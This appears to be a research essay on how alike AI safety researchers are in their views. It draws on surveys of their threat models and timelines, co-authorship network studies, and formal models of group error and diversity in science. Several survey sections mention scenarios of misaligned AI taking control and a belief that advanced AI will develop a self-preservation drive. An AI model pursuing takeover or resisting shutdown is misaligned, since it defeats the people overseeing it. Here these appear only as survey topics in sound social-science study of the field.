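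The table also gives a reason to open the pool before ending referrals. An organisation with 30% new staff a year, a networked pool and referrals reaches 72%. It reaches 67% if it stops using referrals, but 49% if it keeps them and opens the pool. In this model, opening the pool does more than ending referrals whenever q is greater than rh, which here means that more than 42% of the pool came through the network. This assumes that the organisation would hire the outsiders who apply.

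It's unclear how much the real pool depends on personal networks, since respondents to Coefficient Giving's survey named both university groups and writing that anyone could read. Fellowships could estimate this better by asking all their applicants who first told them about AI safety, then comparing the backgrounds and views of those who name someone in the field with those of the other applicants.

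## How far AI safety researchers agree, and with whom they collaborate

Nearly all AI safety researchers agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely that is, how it would happen and what to do about it. Some of the agreement reflects self-selection rather than groupthink, because people who think the danger is imaginary rarely choose a career in preventing it. A better test for groupthink is whether researchers also agree on questions that don't affect whether someone joins the field.

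### Which catastrophe

In 2021, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers who received a survey about threat models answered it. Each had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe (extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and divide 100% probability between five scenarios and "other". In three scenarios, powerful AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future. The other two involve war and deliberate misuse.

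The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Many researchers had strong but opposing opinions, which these medians don't show. Every scenario got at least 70% from someone, while 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. Depending on the scenario, answers were on average 9 to 18 percentage points away from the group's average. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had been split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer.

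The respondents reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some described their own scenarios under "other", most of which had never been written up publicly. A newcomer who learned about threat models from the field's forums would therefore have seen a narrower range than its researchers had in mind.

Since their first year in AI safety, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability estimate for the field's oldest scenario, the one associated with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The median respondent still assigned a combined probability of 50% to the three takeover scenarios.

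### The 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small event for leaders in the field, the Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 and agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

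Some of this spread comes from the wording, since two people who expected the same future could have given quite different numbers. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Nobody at the summit gave less than 5%. In an earlier forecasting tournament, experts' and skilled forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from under one in a million (5th percentile) to 37% (95th percentile). They were considering extinction alone, which is less likely than extinction or disempowerment. Even so, the summit clearly had plenty of pessimists and no real sceptics.

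The attendees agreed much more closely about timing. They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. When 2,778 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, half of the answers fell between about 2045 and some date after 2120. The earlier dates at the summit aren't surprising, because the 2023 question concerned the automation of *all* tasks or occupations and AI progressed quickly between the two surveys. It is harder to explain why the middle half of the answers spanned only five years at the summit, compared with many decades in the 2023 survey.

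Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more resources into preventing AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Opinion leaned slightly toward putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the threat around which the field first developed. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 generally wanted more work on misalignment, and those who expected it later wanted less. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

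### Who was invited

One critic wrote that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment" with views common at two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic objected that the organisers invited people partly for liking certain ideas, asked them to read memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, and then polled them, after which the results appeared as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

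The organiser who published the results conceded part of this, since the event was about existential risk. But attendees soon began voting on which memos deserved attention, and some that the organisers had promoted did worse than others. The organiser also thought that the answers showed a wide range of views, and that many people had completed the survey before they read the memos or the full agenda. If so, the reading list can't explain much of the enthusiasm for work on human takeover, though the choice of whom to invite still could.

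Another commenter named five rival groups that also care about existential risk:

- people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- the Pause AI campaign
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study interactions among many AI systems and their effects on society
- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five groups had decent representation at the summit. The commenter suggested a stricter standard, whether the organisers had invited the few people in each group who most strongly criticise the consensus. This seems like the right measure of intellectual diversity, since an event can include a member of every group and still leave out everyone who would challenge the consensus.

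If the critic's 30% is roughly right, most thinking about AI safety happens outside the best-known network, and a survey of that network will exaggerate how much the field agrees. However, members of each of the five rival groups could still think alike.

### Safety researchers and other AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can control, while the other expects advanced AI to act more like an agent that has its own drives and may be impossible to control. The table shows average agreement with six of the survey's nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

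| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
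| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so the column probably represents seven people, which makes it poor evidence about the whole field. Their answers to the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI averaged 1.29, so they added up to 9, when the lowest possible total was 7. At least five of the seven must therefore have *strongly* disagreed. By the same reasoning, at least five strongly agreed with the last statement. On the self-preservation drive, which is closer to an open scientific question, they were only slightly more convinced than anyone else.

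Other surveys show how unusual the field's priorities are. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3% were most worried about advanced AI threatening human existence. The other 97% don't necessarily dismiss the idea, since someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

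A broader panel of 272 experts was also worried. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed them using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see the rest of the panel's views, and revise. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further precautions. A million deaths or $100 billion in damage could count as catastrophic, so the threshold was far lower than extinction. Power centralisation was among the five risks with the most severe expected harm, which fits the summit's concern about human takeover.

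The panel disagreed most about risks without a historical record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full paper on the same study, lists examples that include misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare. AI safety researchers spend most of their time on these subjects. Full agreement among them would be surprising, and the wide range of probabilities at the summit is roughly what one would expect from people guessing about something that has never happened.

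### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It asked them what they believed and what they thought the community believed.

Most of the researchers favoured evaluations and interpretability, were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, and knew that their colleagues felt the same way. They misjudged their colleagues' views on several other subjects. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but thought that the community did. They also overestimated their colleagues' pessimism about making progress on alignment in time. More than 55% wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, and they underestimated how many others wanted this too.

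These researchers overestimated how closely their colleagues fit the field's stereotype, whereas people usually overestimate how much their friends agree with them. This mistake could lead researchers to act as if they agree more than they do. A researcher who privately expects slow progress, but believes everyone else expects AGI by the end of the decade, may choose a short project or keep quiet. If researchers with different views keep quiet, newcomers hear only the supposed consensus.

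Respondents varied little in gender and politics. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and about 55% of respondents were progressive to some degree, while four called themselves conservative. The women were more likely than the men to want a multidisciplinary field and slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence. Recruiting more women might therefore widen the range of opinion a little, but the evidence is weak because the sample included perhaps a dozen women.

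AE Studio recruited its survey respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. A critic who abandoned the survey partway through thought it would mostly attract junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Neither figure describes researchers who don't read the forums, whose opinions probably differ most.

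Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), 17 safety experts discussed how human-level AI might arrive and go wrong. Seven thought it would look much like existing language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven found the story of takeover by misaligned AI at least partly convincing, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think. This is less surprising because he had sought interviewees with varied opinions, but he also did not manage to interview anyone from MIRI, whose views many interviewees criticised.

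The interviewees also named mistakes the field had made. Common answers were that it was too insular and that it lacked independent thought. Some blamed it for supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race, and some for campaigning for an unhelpful pause.

### Disputes about strategy

The argument about racing and pausing became public in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Because the statement concerns the option to slow down, people who want to stop immediately and people who hope never to stop could both sign it.

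In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued the most detailed plan from any major AI executive for slowing development. Coxon and Amodei both think that AI could get out of control, though only Coxon left the company because of that danger.

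Friends and colleagues also disagree about strategy, at least in Katja Grace's circle. Grace, who studies the future of AI, listed several disputes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation, that society would be unlikely to abandon AI for very long if it did stop, and that involving the public isn't very dangerous. Her impression is that people around her often think otherwise.

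People who broadly share a threat model can therefore disagree strongly about whether to work at Anthropic, whether to campaign for a pause and whether to trust the public. Money may explain part of this disagreement, since company employees have a financial reason to think their employer should carry on. When a critic like Coxon leaves Anthropic, opinion inside the company becomes a little more uniform, but the range of opinion in the field stays the same if the critic remains in it.

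Support for slowing AI development is no longer limited to AI safety researchers. More than 60% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed in 2024 supported pausing or dramatically slowing it. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

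### Safety and ethics

Surveys of AI safety researchers leave out the neighbouring field of AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two arguments that keep the two fields apart. Ethics researchers object that attention to future catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system.

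AI safety and AI ethics researchers have interests in common. Safety researchers who work on interpretability and ethics researchers who work on transparency both want to know why a model gave a certain answer. But if a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men, a safety researcher might say that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher might ask who chose the objective and why the company's past decisions were unfair.

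To measure the divide, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. Papers that score 1 are "pure" safety, those that score 0 are pure ethics, and the rest are mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined.

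Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group. Of the collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5% were between two safety authors, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2% were between two ethics authors. These percentages imply that out of every 100 collaborations, 47 were between two safety authors, 36 were between two ethics authors, and 17 were between one of each. If the same authors had paired up at random, about 51 would have been within a group. On the scale used for the Coleman index, the excess is (0.831 − 0.506) ÷ (1 − 0.506), or about 0.66.

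That looks like strong homophily, but the labelling method produces some of it automatically. A paper's keywords count toward every co-author's score, so working together makes two people's labels more alike. If authors each wrote three papers, a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics, and each author got the label that fit most of their papers, two authors with one paper in common would have the same label 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two with none in common, even though nobody preferred one kind of colleague.

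The 83.1% can't be based on the strict labels, either. Under those labels, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have sorted authors more loosely for this calculation, perhaps by placing mixed authors in whichever group they leaned toward. Only 9.5% of the papers use both sets of keywords, but 51% of authors with two or more papers use both across their work and so count as mixed.

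Roytburg and Miller checked whether their results could be due to chance by comparing the real network with two kinds of randomized network. In the first, they kept every collaboration but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the second, they kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who the collaborators were. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers in each network. In the real network, 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, or about 46 people, compared with 52.9% when labels were shuffled and 38.3% when collaborators were changed.

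The two groups do depend on a few people to connect them, but any two groups in this network would depend on those people nearly as much. The labels account for only about five percentage points. They also make little difference to the network's fragility. After the 50 best-connected authors were removed, 13.2% of the chains ran through the top 1% of those who remained, compared with 14.1% when the labels were shuffled.

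The next table gives the share of author pairs connected by a given number of co-authorship links or fewer.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In this network, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author are connected within five steps. That is lower than the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled, but higher than the figure for pairs of ethics authors. The two groups are divided, but the divide seems to be a region of sparse connections rather than a complete break.

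It's also unclear how many of the "safety" authors belong to the community worried about catastrophe. The safety keywords include "interpretability", "jailbreaking", "testing" and "validation", so the label would fit an academic who explains the decisions of medical image classifiers and has never thought about extinction. Roytburg and Miller had sensible reasons for leaving out preprints, which haven't been peer reviewed and could cause papers to be counted twice. But much of the work by AI companies and safety non-profits appears only as preprints, reports or forum posts, so the people whose insularity is most in question are the most likely to be missing.

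### A network of 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, by a team of social science PhD students, describes a smaller network closer to that community. The team chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, using forum posts, university reading lists and a textbook to find what practitioners consider essential. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors are linked to one another, directly or through a chain of co-authors.

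This is consistent with Roytburg and Miller, because two groups of 900 people with a single joint paper would count as 100% connected, even though almost nobody in one group had worked with anybody in the other. Long author lists also raise the connected share, since each paper connects everyone on its list and these papers have at least nine authors on average.

Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors who most often lay on the shortest chains between others. Most of them had moved between universities, companies and non-profits in mid-career. They fit Granovetter's description of people who change jobs and link their old workplace to their new one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but they were less central than the leading universities because so much of their collaboration was internal.

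The team sees AI safety as a "trading zone", in which different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power without merging. This is plausible, but other researchers pointed out that the findings depend heavily on which papers are included. One estimated that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that MATS and similar programmes together had contributed to 400 or 500. Fellows often list their university as their affiliation, so work done during a fellowship can make universities look more central than they are. A list of famous papers also favours famous authors, who tend to have worked with many people.

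The network contains only people who have written an AI safety paper, so it shows links between sectors within the field but not how many links the field has to hospitals, nuclear regulators or historians. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether people think alike. An economist and a computer scientist may write a paper together because they know different things, and two people who have never met may have learned the same worldview from the same essays.

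### Causes of agreement

Safety researchers in these surveys agree most clearly on whether the danger is serious and how soon human-level AI may arrive. Selection, socialisation and shared evidence could each explain this agreement. Suppose that 80% of safety researchers hold some view, compared with 40% of other AI researchers. Selection would produce this gap if 80% of newcomers already held the view when they joined the field. Socialisation would produce it if only 40% of newcomers held the view, but two-thirds of the rest later adopted it. Shared evidence would produce it if safety researchers had seen convincing results that nobody else had read yet. A survey of current safety researchers would find the same 80% in all three cases.

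*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers some direct evidence of selection. It surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Beforehand, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience had mostly selected itself. Afterward, the share who agreed was 96%, but the share who *strongly* agreed had risen from 73% to 85%, so the speakers may have made people surer of what they already thought.

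Field's survey included a persuasion experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of which warned about the dangers of technology. Their views hardly changed. Field also found that people who knew AI safety terms were less likely to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But worried people may equally seek out the literature. The experiment counts slightly against Field's explanation, although reading a short passage is a much weaker influence than spending three months with a mentor.

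Socialisation should also make veterans differ from newcomers. AE Studio surveyed about 250 members of the effective altruism movement who didn't work on alignment, and found no significant relation between years in the movement and how promising they considered work on AI risk. The test is weak because people who disagreed may have left, and those who joined in different years may have started with different views. Respondents also rated global health above AI risk but expected the movement as a whole to rate AI risk higher, so a recruiter who assumes that an effective altruist puts AI first will often be wrong.

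The 2021 respondents who had lost confidence in the *Superintelligence* scenario must have changed their minds after entering the field, so selection at entry can't explain the change. They might have been following their colleagues, or have noticed that AI was developing differently from how Bostrom had imagined.

Shared evidence is a more plausible explanation for agreement among AI safety researchers when people outside the field reach the same conclusion. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most serious risks. However, the views of researchers at the leading companies diverged from those of university researchers. The company researchers may expect rapid progress because they know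 about unpublished results, because they already expected it when they joined, or because they picked up the expectation at work. All three explanations fit, and the same kinds of explanation fit the agreement among AI safety researchers.

None of these studies shows that network-based recruitment caused the agreement. The surveys of belief don't compare people who entered through friends with those who entered in other ways, and Coefficient Giving's survey of how people entered didn't compare their threat models. Selection can also happen without networks. Worried people may choose the field on their own, and MATS's question about ranking the risks can filter out strangers who give unusual answers. The co-authorship studies have a similar problem, since people may work together because they agree, come to agree because they work together, or do both because they have the same employer.

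A fellowship could separate some of these causes by asking all applicants about their views when they apply and again a year later, whether or not it accepts them. Suppose 50% of all applicants hold a view at the start, compared with 65% of those accepted. Selection by the fellowship would account for this 15-point difference. Suppose also that after a year the share has risen to 80% among accepted applicants and by 5 points among rejected applicants. About 5 points of the 15-point rise among accepted applicants would probably reflect news that everyone saw, and the other 10 the fellowship itself. This division is approximate because rejected applicants may keep reading the field's forums, and stronger candidates may change their minds faster.

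Comparing applicants by how they first heard of the field wouldn't fully show what effect networks have. If 60% of those who heard about it from a friend held a particular view when they applied, compared with 40% of those who found it on their own, networks might be recruiting people who already think alike. But the friends could also have persuaded them before they applied, which would mean socialisation began before recruitment. Answers given in applications also need some caution, because applicants have a good reason to write what they think will get them accepted. MATS already has risk rankings from its summer 2026 applicants, so it could start by asking them the same question again, now that their answers can't affect their applications.

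## When similarity among researchers harms or helps a field

Researchers who think alike tend to make the same mistakes, which matters most when a field has to judge something it can't test. They also understand each other quickly and spend less time on ideas that don't work. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians have tried to work out when the harm outweighs the benefit, and the answer depends largely on how hard the problem is.

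### Correlated errors

Suppose 1,000 researchers estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, and each is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are independent, the early and late estimates nearly cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by about four months. But if they all relied on the same mistaken forecast, averaging their estimates won't remove its error.

When every pair of errors has a correlation of c, and everyone is equally accurate, the average of n judgements is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

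n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

| Researchers | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the average of the 1,000 researchers' estimates is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones, and is typically wrong by just over three years. The equivalent number of independent researchers can never exceed 1/c, where c is the correlation, however many people join. Halving the correlation would improve the average far more than doubling the size of the field.

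Nobody seems to have measured c for AI safety researchers, and you can't estimate it from a survey of their opinions. If c is 0.1, individual estimates will be spread almost as widely as if they were independent, because most of each person's error is still their own. The wide range of probabilities at the 2026 summit is therefore compatible with a large shared mistake. Close agreement can also be harmless if everyone agrees because they are right. Estimating c would require comparing researchers' past forecasts with what happened.

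One more estimate adds almost nothing if it comes from a recruit who shares the field's errors to the usual degree. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the field's adds one full independent judgement to the existing ten. But the field benefits only if it gives the outsider's estimate enough weight, which should be about 9% rather than the 0.1% it would get in a simple average. An organisation that hires one dissenter and then takes a vote will hardly ever change its decisions.

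The formula applies best to judgements that a field has to make without a decisive test, such as which threat deserves the most money. Most research isn't an average of opinions, and 1,000 similar researchers can do more work than ten because they can run a thousand people's experiments whatever they believe. In a search, one success may be enough. If 1,000 researchers look for a flaw in a safety method, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of finding it, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will find it and can show it to the rest. If they all look in the same places, the chance could be as low as 0.5%.

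### Dividing the work

Researchers can use different methods even if they agree about which is best. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by using X-rays or by building models through guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so each of them sensibly uses X-rays, and they have not yet found the structure.

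Kitcher assumed that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it. In one version, each extra person adds less than the one before, and n people have a chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here, p is the method's chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. If at most one of two methods can work, a community of N people should assign this many to the better one, up to a maximum of N:

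N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the other, and k is 0.05. A community of 100 should put 57 people on the better method and 43 on the other, which gives it an 83% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone chose the better method. But a community of 14 or fewer should put everyone on the better method. A larger field therefore has more reason to divide its researchers between methods, and AI safety has more reason to do so now than when it had a few dozen people.

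Ambition can help spread researchers across different methods. Suppose everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize for the discovery. Some people will then move to the less crowded method, where they would compete with fewer people for the prize. In the example, they stop moving when 72 people use the better method and 28 use the other. The community's chance of success is then 81%, almost as high as if it were perfectly organised. This works only if rewards depend on success. A researcher whose next grant depends on a funder's opinion of the method has less reason to switch to the less crowded one.

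Some methods also produce no results until enough people use them, so nobody gains by switching alone and a large community can get stuck with its existing method. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory head to switch and bring the whole group along. In AI safety, a funder could support several people at once to work on a neglected approach, since a single unusual recruit in a conventional team may achieve very little.

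One of Kitcher's real examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence even if it was unreasonable at the time.

A field whose members all share a threat model could in principle divide its work among approaches as well as a field whose members disagree. But some members would have to spend years on an approach they considered second-best, and it's easier to find people to work on an approach if some researchers believe in it.

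### How a field can lose a good idea

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but researchers usually have to find out by trying, and a field that gives up on a method stops learning about it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model to study this problem in 2007. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors and drugs.

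1. Doctors know that an old drug works 50% of the time. A new drug works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and they don't know which.
2. Each doctor begins with a random opinion and prescribes whichever drug seems better.
3. After treating a batch of patients, each doctor looks at the results, along with those of any colleagues they are in touch with, and updates their opinion using the rules of probability.
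4. They repeat this until they all agree.

Suppose the new drug is better but happens to produce a run of bad results. If every doctor sees those results, they may all return to the old drug, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, some will miss the bad results and keep prescribing the new drug, and their findings can eventually persuade everyone else. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better drug.

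Similarly, a 1954 study convinced medical researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, so they largely stopped considering bacteria as a cause of ulcers. The study was flawed, but Robin Warren and Barry Marshall didn't overturn it until the 1980s.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model under many more conditions and found that having fewer connections rarely helped. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients at a time, the advantage was less than two percentage points if the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and a new drug that worked 50.1% of the time, a fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of simulations. Doctors arranged in a ring, each in touch with two others, always reached it, but they took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

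Limiting communication therefore helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Parts of AI safety probably fit that description, since researchers can't run repeated trials of an AI takeover. But Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone knows which version of the model fits a real field. They also find it odd to tell people who are short of data to share less of it. A field could get the same protection if its members demanded more evidence before dropping an idea, or if a few stubborn members kept testing unpopular ones. Recruiting people who start with different opinions is one way to get such stubborn members.

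Zollman (2025) agrees in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that variety matters little for easy problems. For difficult ones, several laboratory experiments have found that groups sometimes do better when their members see less of each other's work, because they try more things. But such groups take longer to agree and, in some models, split permanently into camps. People left to themselves may also explore too little, because a failed attempt sets back the person who makes it, while everyone learns from it.

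A group can also go wrong by sharing conclusions without the evidence behind them. In one of the models Zollman describes, each person privately draws a few marbles from a bag and, in turn, announces a guess about whether the bag holds mostly red or mostly blue. If the first few people say red, the next person may sensibly say red too, despite having drawn more blue. Everyone after that does the same, so their announcements add no information.

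Suppose each of 101 people has a 70% chance of drawing a sample that points to the right colour. If they all announce what their own sample suggests, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. If they instead speak in turn, and each takes account of what earlier speakers said, then about 16% of the time nearly everyone will end up giving the wrong answer, even though no one in the model is biased or irrational. (This assumes that people follow their own sample when the evidence is evenly balanced.)

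Student reading groups can work the same way. Some members skim the text, defer to whoever is leading the discussion, and leave with a conclusion but no argument for it. When they repeat the conclusion to friends, it sounds like another independent opinion.

Researchers can make their errors less correlated, without changing recruitment, by forming their views before they hear anyone else's. The Event Horizon Telescope project did this when imaging a black hole. Four teams worked in isolation, each with its own method, and compared their images only at the end.

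### Diversity and ability

Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that an organisation with a hard problem can sometimes do better by picking capable people at random than by picking the best ones.

In their simulation, 2,000 possible solutions lie in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver is a program with three numbers. A program with the numbers 3, 7 and 12 checks the solution 3 places ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same for 7 and 12 places ahead, and repeats this until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each program starts where the previous one stopped.

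With steps of up to 12 places, the ten programs with the best individual scores reached an average value of 92.56 as a group, while ten random programs reached 94.53. With steps of up to 20 places, the figures were 93.52 and 96.08. The best programs tended to use the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. Random programs were slightly worse alone, but one could often make progress where another had stopped.

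Hong and Page also proved that, for some group sizes, a group drawn at random will do better than a group of the best individuals from a larger random draw. The proof assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every other solution there is some solver who can improve on it, and that one solver is better than all the rest.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If a die is used to pick among six solvers, fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will pick the top solver far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" will be fifty copies of one program, which sometimes fails. The random fifty therefore do better, but no real employer has to choose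 between fifty copies of one applicant and a group that includes every applicant.

Thompson also found an error in the theorem and pointed out that the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. When Thompson reran the simulation, groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group. Thompson concluded that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the original result.

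Some of this criticism has not held up. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that an extra condition repairs the theorem, and that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. When the researchers repeated the simulation with 1,000 sets of random values, the random group beat the best individuals 97.6% of the time.

But Grim and colleagues also found a more serious limitation, which is that a program that does well on one problem has simply been lucky, because the values are random. All nine of the best programs for one set of values used the numbers 4 and 12, while none of the best programs for the next two sets used either number. Grim and colleagues then gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that a program that did well on one problem would also do well on others of the same kind. Groups of these more expert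 programs typically beat more diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models can't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

The theorem is therefore a poor basis for a hiring policy, though the simulation illustrates why it helps if colleagues get stuck in different places. How much ability an employer should give up for such variety depends on whether past success predicts future success. An engineer who has run good experiments on one AI model will probably run good ones on the next. It's much less clear that anyone has a proven ability to predict how AI will cause a catastrophe, so variety is probably worth more in choosing threat models than in running experiments.

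### Outsiders and the spread of ideas in science

Simulations can't show how often real fields miss good ideas from outside. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked for evidence in the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It compared these subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists had survived.

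After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the scientist's subfield and everyone else published more. In a 2015 version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6% on average. Many of the new contributors came from other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but people with useful ideas seem to have been staying away.

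Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. After a star's death, the star's collaborators could still keep a subfield closed. Fewer outsiders entered if the collaborators were a tight-knit group, if they held positions that let them limit access to funding and journals, or if the subfield relied on a narrow set of techniques or ideas. Azoulay and colleagues call some of this evidence suggestive and warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently.

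AI safety researchers have close personal ties and few major funders, so outsiders may stay away for similar reasons. But the field is growing much faster than most of biology, and people in a growing field can start something new while its established researchers are still alive.

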